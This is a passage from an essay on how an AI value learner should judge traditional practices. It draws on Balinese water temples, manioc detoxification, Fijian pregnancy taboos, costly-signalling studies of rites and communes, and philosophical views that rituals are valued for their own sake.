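The effect of losing the temple schedule is hard to isolate because the government's programme also brought in fertilisers and pesticides, as *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* notes. Pesticides can kill the insects that eat planthoppers. Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, reports that the anthropologist Andrew Vayda accused Lansing of confirmation bias and discussed other possible causes of the outbreaks. She also disputes Lansing's view that farmers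 ran the system without their lords. Vayda's criticism makes it doubtful that losing the temple schedule caused the whole disaster, but it has less bearing on the difference in pest losses between synchronised and continual cropping.

Bali is also an imperfect example of a false belief with a hidden benefit. The government overrode the farmers' schedule without correcting their beliefs about the goddess. The farmers also understood much of the benefit, and it was mainly the officials who had missed the temples' function. In a 1998 survey, farmers in upstream subaks mostly considered pests the worse problem, while those downstream worried about water, as the model predicts. Recordings of meetings also suggest that upstream leaders were more willing to synchronise when they feared pests.

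### Detoxifying bitter manioc

Cooks who prepare bitter manioc, or cassava, may know that the raw root is poisonous without knowing what each step of the preparation does. The root has compounds that contain bound cyanide and an enzyme that can release it, but intact cells keep the two apart. Bainbridge (1997), in *On station trials to investigate options*, explains that when a cook breaks up the tissue, the enzyme turns the compounds into less stable ones, which decompose and give off hydrogen cyanide gas. According to *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava*, crushing the roots and drying them in the sun removes 96% to 99% of the cyanide compounds, and soaking, fermenting and roasting them removes about 98%.

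The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon grow mainly bitter manioc, although they could grow milder kinds. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, suspected that its higher yields were part of the reason. Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich imagines a cook who drops the steps that seem pointless. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate symptoms, so her shortcut would appear to work. But the food might slowly poison her family for years before anyone suspected it.

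Real shortcuts have done great harm. Women in Kahemba, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, are supposed to soak the roots for three or four nights. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* reports that they often cut this short during droughts or when trade is brisk. The leftover cyanide, combined with a diet low in protein, can cause konzo, which Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, describe as a sudden and irreversible paralysis. Konzo reportedly affects up to 20% of people in some Kahemba villages.

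The manioc example need not involve a false belief, since a cook may soak the roots simply because her mother did. But it shows that a step can be vital even if nobody present can explain it.

People may not act on a benefit even after it is explained to them. Health workers taught villagers in Mozambique to wet their flour before cooking, which lets more cyanide escape. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* reports that 30–40% of households adopted the method in two villages, and fewer in the third. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, where new cases of konzo kept appearing, 68–94% adopted it.

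### Fish taboos in Fiji

Microscopic algae produce ciguatera toxins, which build up along the food chain and end up in some reef fish. The toxins cause illness that can last for months, and they can harm a fetus or pass into breast milk. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) reports that 58% of the adults sampled in three villages on Yasawa Island, Fiji, had been poisoned by seafood at least once.

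They asked mothers which of 17 foods were taboo during pregnancy. More than 87% named each of the five toxic ones: rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle. Villagers normally eat all five and prize turtles and moray eels. Joseph Henrich later wrote that when he asked for reasons, many women had none, while some said, for example, that eating shark would give the baby rough skin. That explanation is false, but the taboo may still protect the baby.

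Henrich and Henrich then asked 75 women about 269 pregnancies. The women recalled fish poisoning at a rate of 7% a year when neither pregnant nor nursing, 4.3% when pregnant and 2.7% when nursing. Many women avoid all fish early in pregnancy because the smell disgusts them, so the last 28 weeks give a fairer comparison. The rate in those weeks was about 4.8%, roughly 30% below the 7% baseline.

The average woman spent 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years nursing. If the taboos account for the whole difference in poisoning rates, they prevent about 0.27 poisonings per woman. Henrich and Henrich caution that something else may have lowered the rates. Nearly all the women kept the main taboos, so there was no comparison group of women who ignored them. But nursing women reported craving fish and needed more food, which makes it less likely that they were just eating less.

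The villagers also had taboos that seem to serve no purpose, such as a minority of women avoiding octopus or freshwater eels, which are safe. The eel taboo may have spread because freshwater eels resemble the toxic moray. Elsewhere, taboos can do harm. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites evidence from Asia and Africa that pregnant women forgo milk, eggs, fruit and other nutritious foods, and that this contributes to undernutrition. A value learner that protected every pregnancy taboo because of the Fijian results would leave some mothers and babies malnourished.

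### Why a benefit is not yet an explanation

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster objected that a useful effect does not explain why a practice persists. He argued that a proper functional explanation requires that the practice cause the effect and that the effect benefit some group. The people who produce the effect must not intend it, and the people who benefit must not recognise where it comes from. Finally, the effect must help keep the practice going, by a chain of causes that passes through the group. Elster complained that functionalists usually showed that a practice was beneficial and assumed the rest.

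Natural selection provides this kind of feedback for hearts, because animals with bad hearts leave fewer offspring. If nothing similar acts on customs, a custom's age is poor evidence that it is useful. The players in Saral and colleagues' plant game copied high scorers and still passed on an expensive, useless method.

Researchers who study cultural evolution reply that copying can provide the feedback if differences in success are large enough to notice. Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer built a computer model of 172 subaks along two Balinese rivers. Every year, each simulated subak compares its harvest with those of its four closest neighbours and, if any did better, copies the schedule of the best one. No subak in the model needs to understand pests. Within ten simulated years, the schedules settled into a pattern that matched the one the real temples produce. The model's predicted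 yields correlated at about 0.90 with actual yields in 1989. When Lansing and Miller reduced the pest damage in the model, the large blocks of coordinated fields did not form.

The evidence of feedback in Fiji is less direct. Most women had learned their taboos from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, but almost a third mentioned other elders and almost a quarter mentioned respected "wise women". Fewer than 5% mentioned their own experience. Henrich and Henrich argue that if some women in each generation copy the most successful and knowledgeable, this can correct errors that arise within families. They showed that villagers chose older women with a reputation for knowing medicinal plants, but not that these women or their children were healthier. One fewer poisoning for every four women is also a small difference to learn from. Nobody has shown that copying sustains the taboos, though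 it probably could.

Feedback can also make Elster's other conditions harder to meet, such as the condition that the benefit be unintended. Balinese farmers who synchronise planting because they fear pests intend the benefit, so their reasons explain much of what they do. This helps a value learner, because it can learn about the benefit by asking the farmers.

A well-known claim about the Naskapi, caribou hunters in Labrador, shows that a proposed function for a practice can sound convincing without much evidence. To decide where to hunt, the Naskapi heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as directions. In 1957 the sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore suggested that this helped them by randomising where they hunted. Hunters who keep returning to places where they have succeeded become predictable, and the caribou may learn to avoid those places. Moore's explanation requires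 that the cracks point in more or less random directions, that the hunters follow them, and that the caribou learn from the hunters' habits. He worked from published descriptions and measured none of this, and later critics found little evidence for his idea. An AI system that has read enough anthropology could invent an equally convincing function for almost any practice.

### Effects that people would reject

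Even if an effect is real, people may not value it. The functionalist can say that they would value it if they knew about it, but that prediction will sometimes be wrong.

This view is probably right about the Fijian mothers. A woman who learned about ciguatera would very likely keep avoiding rock cod while pregnant, and she might be glad to hear that octopus is safe.

People who knew the facts would be less likely to want other effects preserved. Malinowski wrote that people use myths to account for privileges and great social inequalities, and Hong lists maintaining hierarchies among the hidden functions that scholars have attributed to magic. *Food taboos* describes communities in Papua New Guinea that consider women permanently sickly because they menstruate, and forbid them fresh meat, juicy bananas and red forest fruits. People there believe that if a menstruating woman eats an animal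 caught in a trap, future traps will fail. According to the same article, part of a society sometimes uses taboos to keep foods for itself. If the women learned that the traps would work anyway and that the rule left more meat for men, few of them would likely want to keep it.

Radcliffe-Brown's notion of function doesn't distinguish this taboo from one that protects babies, because both may help keep a social structure going. Unlike the organs of a body, the members of a society have interests of their own.

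A useful effect can help some people and hurt others, even when they all want the same thing. Suppose the downstream farmer in Bali would lose 0.3 to the water shortage if both farmers planted together, but only 0.2 to pests if they planted separately. Planting together raises their total harvest from 1.6 to 1.7 but cuts the downstream farmer's own harvest from 0.8 to 0.7. Lansing and Miller point out that the upstream farmer can solve this by sharing water. If each loses 0.15, both harvest 0.85, which is more than the 0.8 each would get by planting separately.

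### What to check before a practice lapses

A value learner should therefore find out what a practice does before letting it lapse, and then judge each effect by the participants' own goals. It could compare villages that keep the practice with villages that have dropped it, or help a few willing villages try going without it. In Bali, the government changed most of the terraces within a few years, which did much more damage than a small trial would have. The learner should be most careful where harm would be slow to appear or impossible to undo, as with konzo.

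How long a value learner should keep a practice going while investigating it depends on whether people could revive it. Suppose the learner knows that a ceremony uses up 3 units a year and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it has a hidden benefit worth 5 units a year. Keeping the ceremony for another year loses 2.5 units on average. If the investigation would reveal any benefit, keeping the ceremony also preserves a one-in-ten chance of gaining a net 2 units every year from then on, which is worth 0.2 units a year on average. These gains make up for the loss after about thirteen years, but only if a lapsed ceremony can't be revived. If the villagers could easily start again, they might as well stop while the learner investigates.

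A useful effect can sometimes be preserved without the practice that produces it. A printed calendar could give village D its common planting date without the ceremony's burden of 3. But a substitute may not serve all of the practice's functions, and Lansing and Miller note that the Balinese temples have many besides scheduling. The learner can tell the villagers what it has found, so that the benefit is no longer latent and they can compare the ceremony with the calendar themselves.

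## The view that practices are valued as signals of commitment

The people of village C trust one another partly because they see who gives up food and a day's work for the ceremony. A printed calendar could not replace the ceremony there, as it could in village D, because anyone can own a calendar. If most practices are like village C's, people put up with burdensome ceremonies because the burden helps them work out whom they can rely on, and making a ceremony easier could stop it from serving that purpose.

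The idea came to anthropology from biology and economics. ProSocial World's *What does the onlooker see?* gives two standard examples: a peacock's elaborate tail, which signals his genetic quality, and a university degree, which signals a job applicant's intelligence and connections. The anthropologist William Irons applied the idea to religion. People who hunt together or defend one another all do better if everyone contributes, but each would do better still by leaving the work to the others. Irons argued that religious acts are harder to fake than promises to help, because they take time and goods and are sometimes painful.

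### The separating condition

In *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?* (2003), the anthropologist Richard Sosis points out a problem with this argument. The Hutterites, a Christian group who live in farming colonies, worship daily and give up radios, jewellery, dancing and gambling. An outsider could do all this without believing the doctrine. If membership is worth the burden, outsiders should join and live off the others' work. If the burden is heavy enough to keep them out, it is hard to see why members accept it.

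Both can hold only if the same rite is a lighter burden for committed people than for others. Let B be how much more a person gains by belonging to a group of believers than to a group of sceptics. In Sosis's model, a rite is stable when:

cost to a believer < B < cost to a sceptic

Suppose that in village C the trust a person earns by attending the ceremony is worth 5, and that committed villagers perceive the burden of attending as 3, while uncommitted ones perceive it as 7. Committed villagers then gain 2 by taking part, while uncommitted ones would lose 2. Only the committed attend, so neighbours are right to trust anyone they see there.

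The rite separates believers from sceptics because its burden is lighter for believers. If the burden were 7 for everyone, nobody would take part, and if it were 3 for everyone, everybody would. Sosis adds that a rite has to be demanding enough to deter sceptics, however easy believers find it. He expects groups to demand more as their members' opportunities elsewhere improve, and he thinks this helps explain why ultra-Orthodox Jews now apply stricter food rules than ever before.

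### How belief can make a rite cheaper

Prayer takes as much time for a sceptic as for a believer, but Sosis thinks belief changes how people see the alternatives. Someone who expects eternal damnation for breaking a fast will hardly be tempted to eat, while a sceptic will find the fast harder as the hours pass. He also thinks that performing rites produces belief, especially in people who start out undecided. Some of his evidence for this is weak. He cites a flying-saucer group whose faith supposedly surged, but archival records have since contradicted that account.

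Researchers in Mauritius tested whether believers see a ritual as less of a burden than outsiders do. They asked Tamil Hindus and Christians to imagine taking part in either a strenuous hike or the kavadi, a Hindu procession in which people pierce their skin and carry heavy decorated altars. About 77% of the Tamils thought the kavadi would hurt only a little or not at all, compared with 41% of the Christians. However, Tamils customarily expect participants to hide their pain, which may have influenced the answers. The Tamils expected the kavadi to be more expensive than the Christians did. They also listed more benefits and thought the ritual was more likely to help with illness or money troubles.

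The separating condition can also hold this way. Committed villagers may see the same burden of 7 as everyone else but expect a god to make up for 4 of it, so they expect a net burden of 3.

### Two ways to end the signal

If a false belief makes the rite feel less burdensome to believers, correcting it raises their burden to 7. The trust they would gain by attending is still worth only 5, so they stay at home like everyone else. They may be as loyal as before, but they have lost a way to show it.

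An AI system could also end the signal by trying to help. Suppose it notices that people want to be trusted and offers everyone a substitute, such as a short pledge. Making the pledge would lower anyone's payoff by 1, but as long as it earned trust, they would gain 4 overall. Everyone would therefore make it, and neighbours would learn nothing from seeing it made.

| | Cost to committed villagers | Cost to uncommitted villagers | Who takes part |
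|---|---|---|---|
| The original rite | 3 | 7 | Only the committed |
| The rite after correction | 7 | 7 | Nobody |
| An easy substitute | 1 | 1 | Everybody |
| A substitute that keeps a gap | 1 | 6 | Only the committed |

The last row shows that a value learner could in principle improve on the ceremony. A rite that cost each committed villager 1 and everyone else 6 would reveal as much as the old one and save each committed villager 2. But such a rite may be hard to find, and being useful in practical ways can make a rite a worse signal of commitment. Suppose the villagers showed their commitment by digging a well, and each digger received water worth 3. An uncommitted villager's net cost would fall from 7 to 4, so he would dig too.

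Whether a correction ends the signal depends on which belief it removes. The belief that a ceremony brings rain does little to make taking part less of a burden for believers than for others, because rain also falls on the fields of people who stay at home. A belief creates that difference only if it concerns a benefit reserved for those who take part, such as healing or salvation, or a god's punishment of those who don't. Some of the difference may not come from false beliefs. People who are fond of their neighbours may mind the day's work less, and they will still mind it less after they learn that the ceremony doesn't bring rain.

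### Strict communes

Communes are a natural test of the theory because they collapse if members stop working for one another. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records of the restrictions and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members. The communes that demanded more lasted longer, but only if they were religious, as Ruffle and Sosis (2003) note in *Does It Pay To Pray?*.

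The separating condition alone does not predict this difference between religious and secular communes, since members of a strict secular commune also have to give things up. Sosis and Bressler suggest that religious rites work better because nobody can verify or disprove the supernatural beliefs behind them, so those beliefs are more stable. If so, a value learner could not safely replace a religious rite with an equally burdensome secular one. Facts also cannot correct a belief that nobody can disprove, although the belief that a ceremony brings rain can be disproved.

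The records cannot show that strict rules made the communes last longer, because people willing to accept such rules may have been so committed that their commune would have lasted anyway. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, by Bader, Mencken and Parker, examined 454 modern American communes and found that religion itself had no significant direct effect on survival after controlling for other factors. A commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land did matter. This result is about religion, not strictness, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding on costly demands.

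### An envelope on the kibbutz

Ruffle and Sosis measured cooperation directly on Israeli kibbutzim, collective settlements whose members traditionally share all income equally. They matched seven religious kibbutzim with secular ones of similar size, age and wealth, and visited 558 members in their homes. Each member played a game once with an anonymous partner from the same kibbutz.

The partners shared an envelope of 100 shekels, then about $25, and each decided privately how much to take. If they took more than 100 between them, both got nothing. Otherwise the researchers increased the remainder by half and split it equally, so each player received 0.75 shekels for every shekel left. Both players would receive 75 shekels if neither took anything, compared with 50 if each took 50. But either could gain by taking slightly more, as long as the total stayed within 100.

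Orthodox Judaism requires men, but not women, to pray in a group three times a day. Religious men who attended synagogue daily took 27.2 shekels on average, compared with 33.1 for other religious men and 33.7 for religious women. Among the women, attendance was unrelated to how much they took. Ruffle and Sosis suggest that women's attendance does not serve as a signal because the community does not require it.

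The comparison with secular kibbutzim is much less convincing. Religious men took 29.9 shekels on average and secular men 30.1. Ruffle and Sosis report that religious men took about 12 shekels less after controlling for other factors, but their controls make this an odd comparison between a religious man who has only just joined his kibbutz and a secular man who works on his kibbutz and never eats in its dining hall. Secular members ate there eight or nine times a week on average, and those who ate there more often tended to take less.

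Men decide how often to pray, so cooperative men may be more likely to attend. The published version of *Does It Pay To Pray?* allows that the link between prayer and cooperation may come from this selection or from a causal effect. Both explanations are compatible with the signalling theory, which only requires that devout people be more cooperative on average. But a value learner needs to know which is right. If prayer makes men cooperative, a kibbutz that stops praying will become less cooperative. If prayer only reveals which men are cooperative, those men will stay cooperative, but their neighbours will find it harder to identify them.

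### Pain and donations at a festival

In *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (2013), Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues studied the Hindu festival of Thaipusam in Mauritius, which includes the kavadi. According to PsyPost's *Painful and extreme rituals enhance social cohesion and charity*, they compared people who performed or watched the kavadi with people who only sang and prayed together. The study included 86 men.

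Each participant received ten 20-rupee coins, roughly two days' wages for an unskilled worker, for completing a survey and could then donate anonymously to charity. Xygalatas said in UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals* that people who performed the painful ritual gave over twice as much as those in the milder one. Performers who reported more pain also gave more.

Friends and relatives who had only watched the kavadi were about as generous as the performers, which is hard to explain with the signalling theory. They had not undergone the ordeal, so they could not have shown their commitment by enduring it. Watching may have moved them to be generous, or generous families may be more likely to produce kavadi performers. The researchers did not assign anyone to a ritual, so the results fit both explanations.

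### What the neighbours notice

A signal also works only if its audience understands it. The anthropologist Eleanor Power spent 20 months in two South Indian villages with Hindu and Christian residents. She found in *Discerning devotion* (2016) that villagers saw devout neighbours as more generous and trustworthy, and in *Social support networks and religiosity in rural South India* (2017) that they were more likely to name devout neighbours as people who helped them.

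Some villagers let others pierce them with hooks and swing them from a crane. *Religious actions convey pro-social intent* (2016), an account of Power's research, reports that regular worship often had a bigger effect on a person's reputation than these dramatic acts. This is compatible with the separating condition, since years of weekly attendance may deter an uncommitted person more than one painful day. Less demanding acts can earn trust too. In the Tyvan Republic in southern Siberia, some people regularly leave food, money or tobacco for local spirits at stone cairns. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* cites evidence that others consider them more trustworthy than people who don't. A value learner therefore can't judge how strongly a rite signals commitment by how painful it is.

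People's existing reputation may also influence whether they take part in public acts of devotion. Dumas, Barker and Power report in *When does reputation lie?* that prominent villagers seem to gain more from these acts than marginalised ones. Suppose the ceremony in village C earns a prominent person trust worth 5 but earns a poor widow only 2. She is committed, but taking part is a burden of 3 for her, so she stays at home and her neighbours wrongly conclude that she does not care. Keeping the rite for the sake of trust would also preserve this unfairness.

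### Displays that spread belief, and beliefs that control others

Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist who studied taboos in Fiji, has proposed another explanation for demanding rites. He calls them credibility-enhancing displays, meaning acts that people would be unlikely to perform unless they believed what they said. A child who hears that a god rewards fasting has more reason to believe it if the adults fast. In his theory, rites help learners decide what to believe, rather than helping neighbours decide whom to trust as in the signalling theory.

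Henrich's theory can explain why people who only watched the kavadi were generous, if watching strengthened their faith. It may also explain why stricter communes survived longer only if they were religious, if the sacrifices they required helped pass on beliefs that encouraged cooperation. His theory is compatible with the signalling theory, since the same fast can persuade a child that a belief is true and reassure a neighbour that the person fasting is committed. But it raises another problem for a value learner that tries to correct a belief and preserve the rite. If adults keep making great sacrifices to perform the rite, their children may take this as evidence for the belief the learner has corrected.

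Léo Fitouchi, Manvir Singh and colleagues propose instead that people spread beliefs in supernatural punishment because they want others to cooperate and expect fear of the gods to help. Such a belief can spread even if it does not improve anyone's behaviour, as long as people think it will. On this account, the people who promote the belief value their neighbours' good conduct and might accept another way of securing it. The people who fear the punishment might be glad to learn that it is not real, although they may also want their neighbours to keep fearing it.

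### Group membership as the real aim

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested a simple way for a value learner to handle these cases. Groups press their members to conform in their beliefs and preferences, and Armstrong thinks a strong desire to stay in the group underlies this conformity. Once the learner has identified that desire, it can treat the conformity as a means of satisfying it. A person could do what the group requires without changing their beliefs, perhaps with an AI's help, or could decide that membership is worth giving up some beliefs. Armstrong thinks most cases of signalling can be handled the same way.

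This view fits some people well. Sosis cites the anthropologist Jean Ensminger's argument that Islam spread in Africa partly because conversion made traders more trusted and gave them better access to credit. A convert who wanted only the credit would welcome an easier way to get it.

The suggestion works less well when a learner applies it to everybody. Suppose an AI system makes the ceremony so comfortable for an uncommitted villager that his cost falls from 7 to 3, so he now gains 2 by attending. If every household has such a system, all the uncommitted villagers attend, and neighbours can no longer infer commitment from attendance. Each system has served its user's wish to belong, but together they have destroyed much of what made belonging worthwhile. A learner should therefore consider what would happen if it gave everyone the same help.

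Private rites are also hard to explain as a way to stay in the group. Many religions require prayers or food rules that people could ignore at home without anyone finding out. Sosis thinks that people who keep them convince themselves of their own commitment, which makes the public rites easier to bear. But someone who says grace alone may simply be thanking God. Armstrong himself notes that some believers want to keep their faith, and for them belief is not just a requirement for membership.

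### The signal, the trust or the group

People who perform demanding rites often give reasons other than showing commitment. In a project report on Grantome, Power notes that villagers speak of boons from the gods as well as *perumai*, meaning reputation or "bigness". *Effects of extreme ritual practices on psychophysiological well-being* describes painful rituals as remedies that many cultures prescribe, especially for mental illness. A man who performs the kavadi to cure an illness may also earn his neighbours' trust, but for him this is a latent function that he did not seek, and he might prefer to be treated by a doctor.

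The studies of communes, kibbutzim, festivals and villages cannot show whether people value being trusted, expressing loyalty or the group itself, because a person who takes part usually gets all three. A value learner would need cases in which people can get one without the others. If a village acquired a reliable record of who keeps promises, people who wanted only to be trusted could skip the ceremony. Those who wanted to express their loyalty might still attend, even though their neighbours already knew of it. Those who cared most about the group might accept any rite that the others accepted, but would be reluctant to change alone. One theory of genital cutting similarly holds that families continue it as a marriage convention that none can safely abandon alone.

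If a learner finds that people want the group, it should let them choose a new rite together, since a private substitute for each household would not help. It should also look at how the group treats outsiders. In an earlier envelope-game experiment, Ruffle and Sosis found that kibbutz members took 35.2 shekels when their partner lived in a city, about as much as city residents took. They were more generous only to their own community. McKay and Whitehouse (2014), in *Religion and Morality*, warn that behaviour can serve a group and still harm other people, and cite a finding that attendance at religious services predicts support for suicide attacks. The trust that is worth 5 to each person in village C could help them raid the next village, and the separating condition leaves out that village's losses.

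## The view that people value the practice itself

The Confucian philosopher Xunzi wrote in the third century BCE that when people pray for rain and it rains, it would have rained anyway. He still wanted officials to hold the ceremony. He thought educated people saw it as the proper way to mark a serious occasion, while ordinary people thought spirits were involved, and he considered the educated view better.

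Xunzi's view fits village B, where people know that the ceremony does not bring rain and continue it because the rite itself is worth 5 to them. Some twentieth-century philosophers and anthropologists went further, arguing that many rites never depended on a belief about causes, so correcting such a belief gives people little reason to stop.

### Wittgenstein's objection to Frazer

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein began the notes that make up *Remarks on Frazer's The Golden Bough* in 1931. In them he objected that Frazer's view of magic as failed science makes people's religious lives look like a series of mistakes. He argued that only an opinion can be mistaken, and that a religious symbol does not rest on an opinion. People kiss a picture of someone they love without supposing that the kiss affects that person. When Wittgenstein was angry, he sometimes hit the ground with his stick,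 though he did not think the ground was to blame or that hitting it would help. He thought all rites were like this.

One of Frazer's own examples supports Wittgenstein's view. In some societies, a woman adopts a boy by pulling him through her clothes, as if giving birth to him. Wittgenstein thought it would be crazy to suppose that she believes she has given birth. The rite makes the boy her son, and telling her the facts of biology would not change that.

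Wittgenstein's argument about rain is weaker. Frazer described African "Kings of the Rain", whom people approached at the end of March, when the rains were due. Wittgenstein argued that if people thought a king could make rain, they would have asked him during the dry months. But people can believe that a rite works only under the right conditions, just as a farmer who believes in fertiliser does not spread it on snow. In Frazer's account, each householder also gave the king a cow, which is a lot to give for a rite they didn't expect to bring rain.

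Wittgenstein also pointed out that a man who stabs an enemy's image still builds his hut out of real wood. This shows that the man can tell magic from carpentry, but he may still expect magic to do things that carpentry cannot.

Wittgenstein conceded that people often give up a practice after discovering an error behind it. But he said that pointing out an error is not enough to end a people's religious practices, and concluded that those practices do not rest on error. A value learner could use this as a test by asking whether people would stop a practice if they knew the truth. However, Wittgenstein gave no evidence for his claim about religion. People who continue after hearing a correction may also not believe it.

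Lima (2026), in *Religion, Meaning, and the Limits of Explanation*, reads Wittgenstein as rejecting the idea that scientific progress will make religion obsolete. On this reading, a village could have accurate weather forecasts and still have good reason to hold its ceremony.

### Rites for facing failure

The British philosopher Peter Winch had read Wittgenstein's notes before their publication and applied similar ideas to the Azande. In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), he argued that Zande farmers do everything practical they can to protect their crops, and that their rites are not another way of protecting them. A crop may fail whatever the farmer does, and he has to be able to carry on if it does. Winch thought the rites could help him accept this. He compared them to Christian prayer in the spirit of "thy will be done". Someone who prays in this spirit depends less on the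 results than someone who uses prayer as a technique for getting them.

If Winch was right, better irrigation would not make a ceremony pointless, because something can always go wrong. A value learner that replaced the ceremony with irrigation could leave people without a way to face the years when the water fails.

Berel Dov Lerner (1995), in *Understanding a (Secular) Primitive Society*, objects that Winch chose the wrong people to illustrate his account. Winch took his facts from Evans-Pritchard, who thought that the Azande, in their magic, attributed both good and bad fortune to human powers. In Lerner's reading, this gave them false confidence in their control over nature. Evans-Pritchard wrote that he had never heard a Zande pray. He found something much closer to Winch's description among the Nuer of southern Sudan, who had little magic and saw themselves as dependent on God. A value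 learner therefore cannot assume that an account that fits one people's rites also fits another's.

Hong's evidence of private doubts and of punishments for rainmakers also counts against reading the rites as purely expressive. The view is defensible if it claims only that many people value a rite partly for its own sake.

### Set acts and later meanings

The anthropologists Caroline Humphrey and James Laidlaw studied Jain temple worship in Jaipur, India, for *The Archetypal Actions of Ritual* (1994). Worshippers bathe a statue of a Jina, anoint it with sandalwood paste, and offer flowers, incense, lamps and rice. In Jain doctrine, Jinas are teachers who have escaped the cycle of rebirth and do not answer prayers. When Humphrey and Laidlaw asked what the acts meant, people explained the same act differently, and some had no explanation.

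Humphrey and Laidlaw concluded that ritual acts differ from ordinary ones in how they relate to intentions. Whether a man moving his arm is waving goodbye or swatting a fly depends on what he means to do. But tradition has already established what counts as offering a lamp, so a worshipper who does it while thinking about something else has still offered the lamp. Worshippers can give the act their own meaning, and Jain teachers encourage them to.

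For practices of this kind, the justifying belief may be an interpretation that people added to an act they were already performing. If a value learner corrects that belief, people can find another. A learner that treats the first explanation it is given as the goal may pursue something that other worshippers have never thought of.

Humphrey and Laidlaw observed that after some rites participants mainly ask whether they got it right, while after others, such as a shaman's healing, they mainly ask whether it worked. This is a useful clue for a value learner, since village A would ask only whether its ceremony worked, while village B would also ask whether it was done correctly. An observer's own background can bias how they interpret a rite. McKay and Whitehouse note that some religious traditions emphasise correct practice over correct belief, while others do the reverse. Someone raised in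 a tradition that emphasises belief may look for a creed behind every rite.

The sociologist Adam Seligman and three colleagues, in *Ritual and Its Consequences* (2008), describe ritual as creating a shared "as if". One of their examples is politeness. A person who says "please" when asking for the salt treats the other diner as free to refuse. Both know that refusing would be very odd, but nobody is lying, and the courtesy is real. Confucius similarly recommended sacrificing to spirits as if they were present.

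A village could address the clouds in this way while knowing that they cannot hear. But people who believe the clouds hear them are not acting "as if" they do, so this account may describe what a ceremony could become after that belief is corrected better than what it was before.

### Why people copy rites exactly

People often resist even tiny changes to a rite. In 2011, the Catholic Church changed the English wording of the Mass. When the priest said "The Lord be with you", congregations now had to reply "And with your spirit" instead of "And also with you". Stein, Schroeder and colleagues recount in *When Alterations Are Violations* that some Catholics called such changes an affront.

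Psychologists partly explain this exactness by causal opacity, meaning that an observer cannot see how an action would bring about its supposed result. Someone who watches a neighbour crack a nut with a stone can see what the stone is for and may look for a better one. But if the neighbour walks three times around a field, the observer cannot tell whether two circuits would do or whether the direction matters, so the safest course is to copy everything. Stein and colleagues cite research suggesting that opacity shifts learners' attention from the outcome to the procedure, which encourages children to imitate it. Learners can then come to value the procedure for its own sake.

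Exact copying does not prove that people have come to value the practice itself. A cook may keep every step in preparing bitter manioc only because she does not know which one makes it safe. Fear can have the same effect. Suppose one villager values the traditional form of the ceremony at 5, and another expects a god to take 5 from anyone who changes it. Both will defend the form equally strictly, but if they learn that the god does not exist, only the first will still have a reason to keep it.

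### A safer circumcision

Stein and colleagues tested whether people object to changing a rite even when they agree that the change would do good. They recruited 90 Jewish and 96 Muslim adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Both religions practise male circumcision, but the Jewish ceremony has a more fixed form. For example, it takes place on the eighth day of a boy's life, while Islam sets no fixed age. In line with this difference, Jewish participants rated their ceremony's ritual features at 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 3, and Muslim participants rated theirs at 2.13.

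The researchers told participants that the US government was considering a law requiring circumcisions to be done in a hospital by a medical professional. Each participant read two invented Twitter posts by prominent members of their own religion, one supporting the law and one opposing it. About 84% of participants agreed that the hospital procedure would be safer, with almost no difference between the two groups.

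Jewish participants were nevertheless angrier at the post supporting the change (3.12 on a 7-point scale) than at the post supporting the status quo (2.33). They also considered the post supporting the change more immoral. Muslim participants reacted to the two posts almost identically, with anger ratings of 2.66 and 2.57.

These effects are small. Even the higher figure for Jewish participants is below the middle of the scale. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant for immorality but narrowly missed the usual threshold for anger. The sample came from one website and may not represent either religion. The proposal also involved a government law, so some participants may have objected to the state regulating their religion rather than to the hospital. Jews and Muslims also differ in many ways besides how ritualised their ceremonies are.

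Other researchers have accused one of the five authors, Francesca Gino, of using falsified data in other papers, which she denies. In 2023, her four co-authors published the results of an audit on Many Co-Authors, a website about where the data in her joint papers came from. They said that she had neither collected nor analysed the data for this paper, and that they had found no problems that would affect its conclusions.

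Another of the paper's experiments suggests that people care about more than the form. Stein and colleagues asked 604 Americans to imagine someone standing or staying seated during the Pledge of Allegiance. Average anger was 1.41 if the person stood as usual, 2.45 if they forgot to stand, and 2.18 if they sat to make the pledge more inclusive of disabled people. If they sat because of a leg injury, it was 1.64, which was not significantly different from the figure for standing. The person stayed seated in all three of these last cases, so participants must have been reacting to the reason for it.

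Stein and colleagues think people protect rites because the rites stand for their group's values. Their participants therefore fall somewhere between village B, which loves its ceremony, and village C, which uses its ceremony to show commitment.

Fear of other people may also keep a rite unchanged. In another experiment, Catholics who watched a video of someone altering the sign of the cross were more willing to give that person unpleasant church chores, such as cleaning toilets. In such a group, someone who wants a change has good reason to keep quiet. Such fear can explain why one person conforms, but not why the others are angry. Their anger doesn't require a belief in divine punishment either. In a study about a work team's secular warm-up chant, participants were angrier at a boss who altered the chant if it was more like a ritual.

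### Goods that have no substitute

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explained what people could lose if someone replaced their practice with a more efficient one. In *After Virtue* (1981), he imagines teaching chess to a clever child who does not care about the game but badly wants sweets. If the sweets are the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat. Later the child may come to enjoy what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of strategic imagination, and would then be defeating only himself or herself by cheating.

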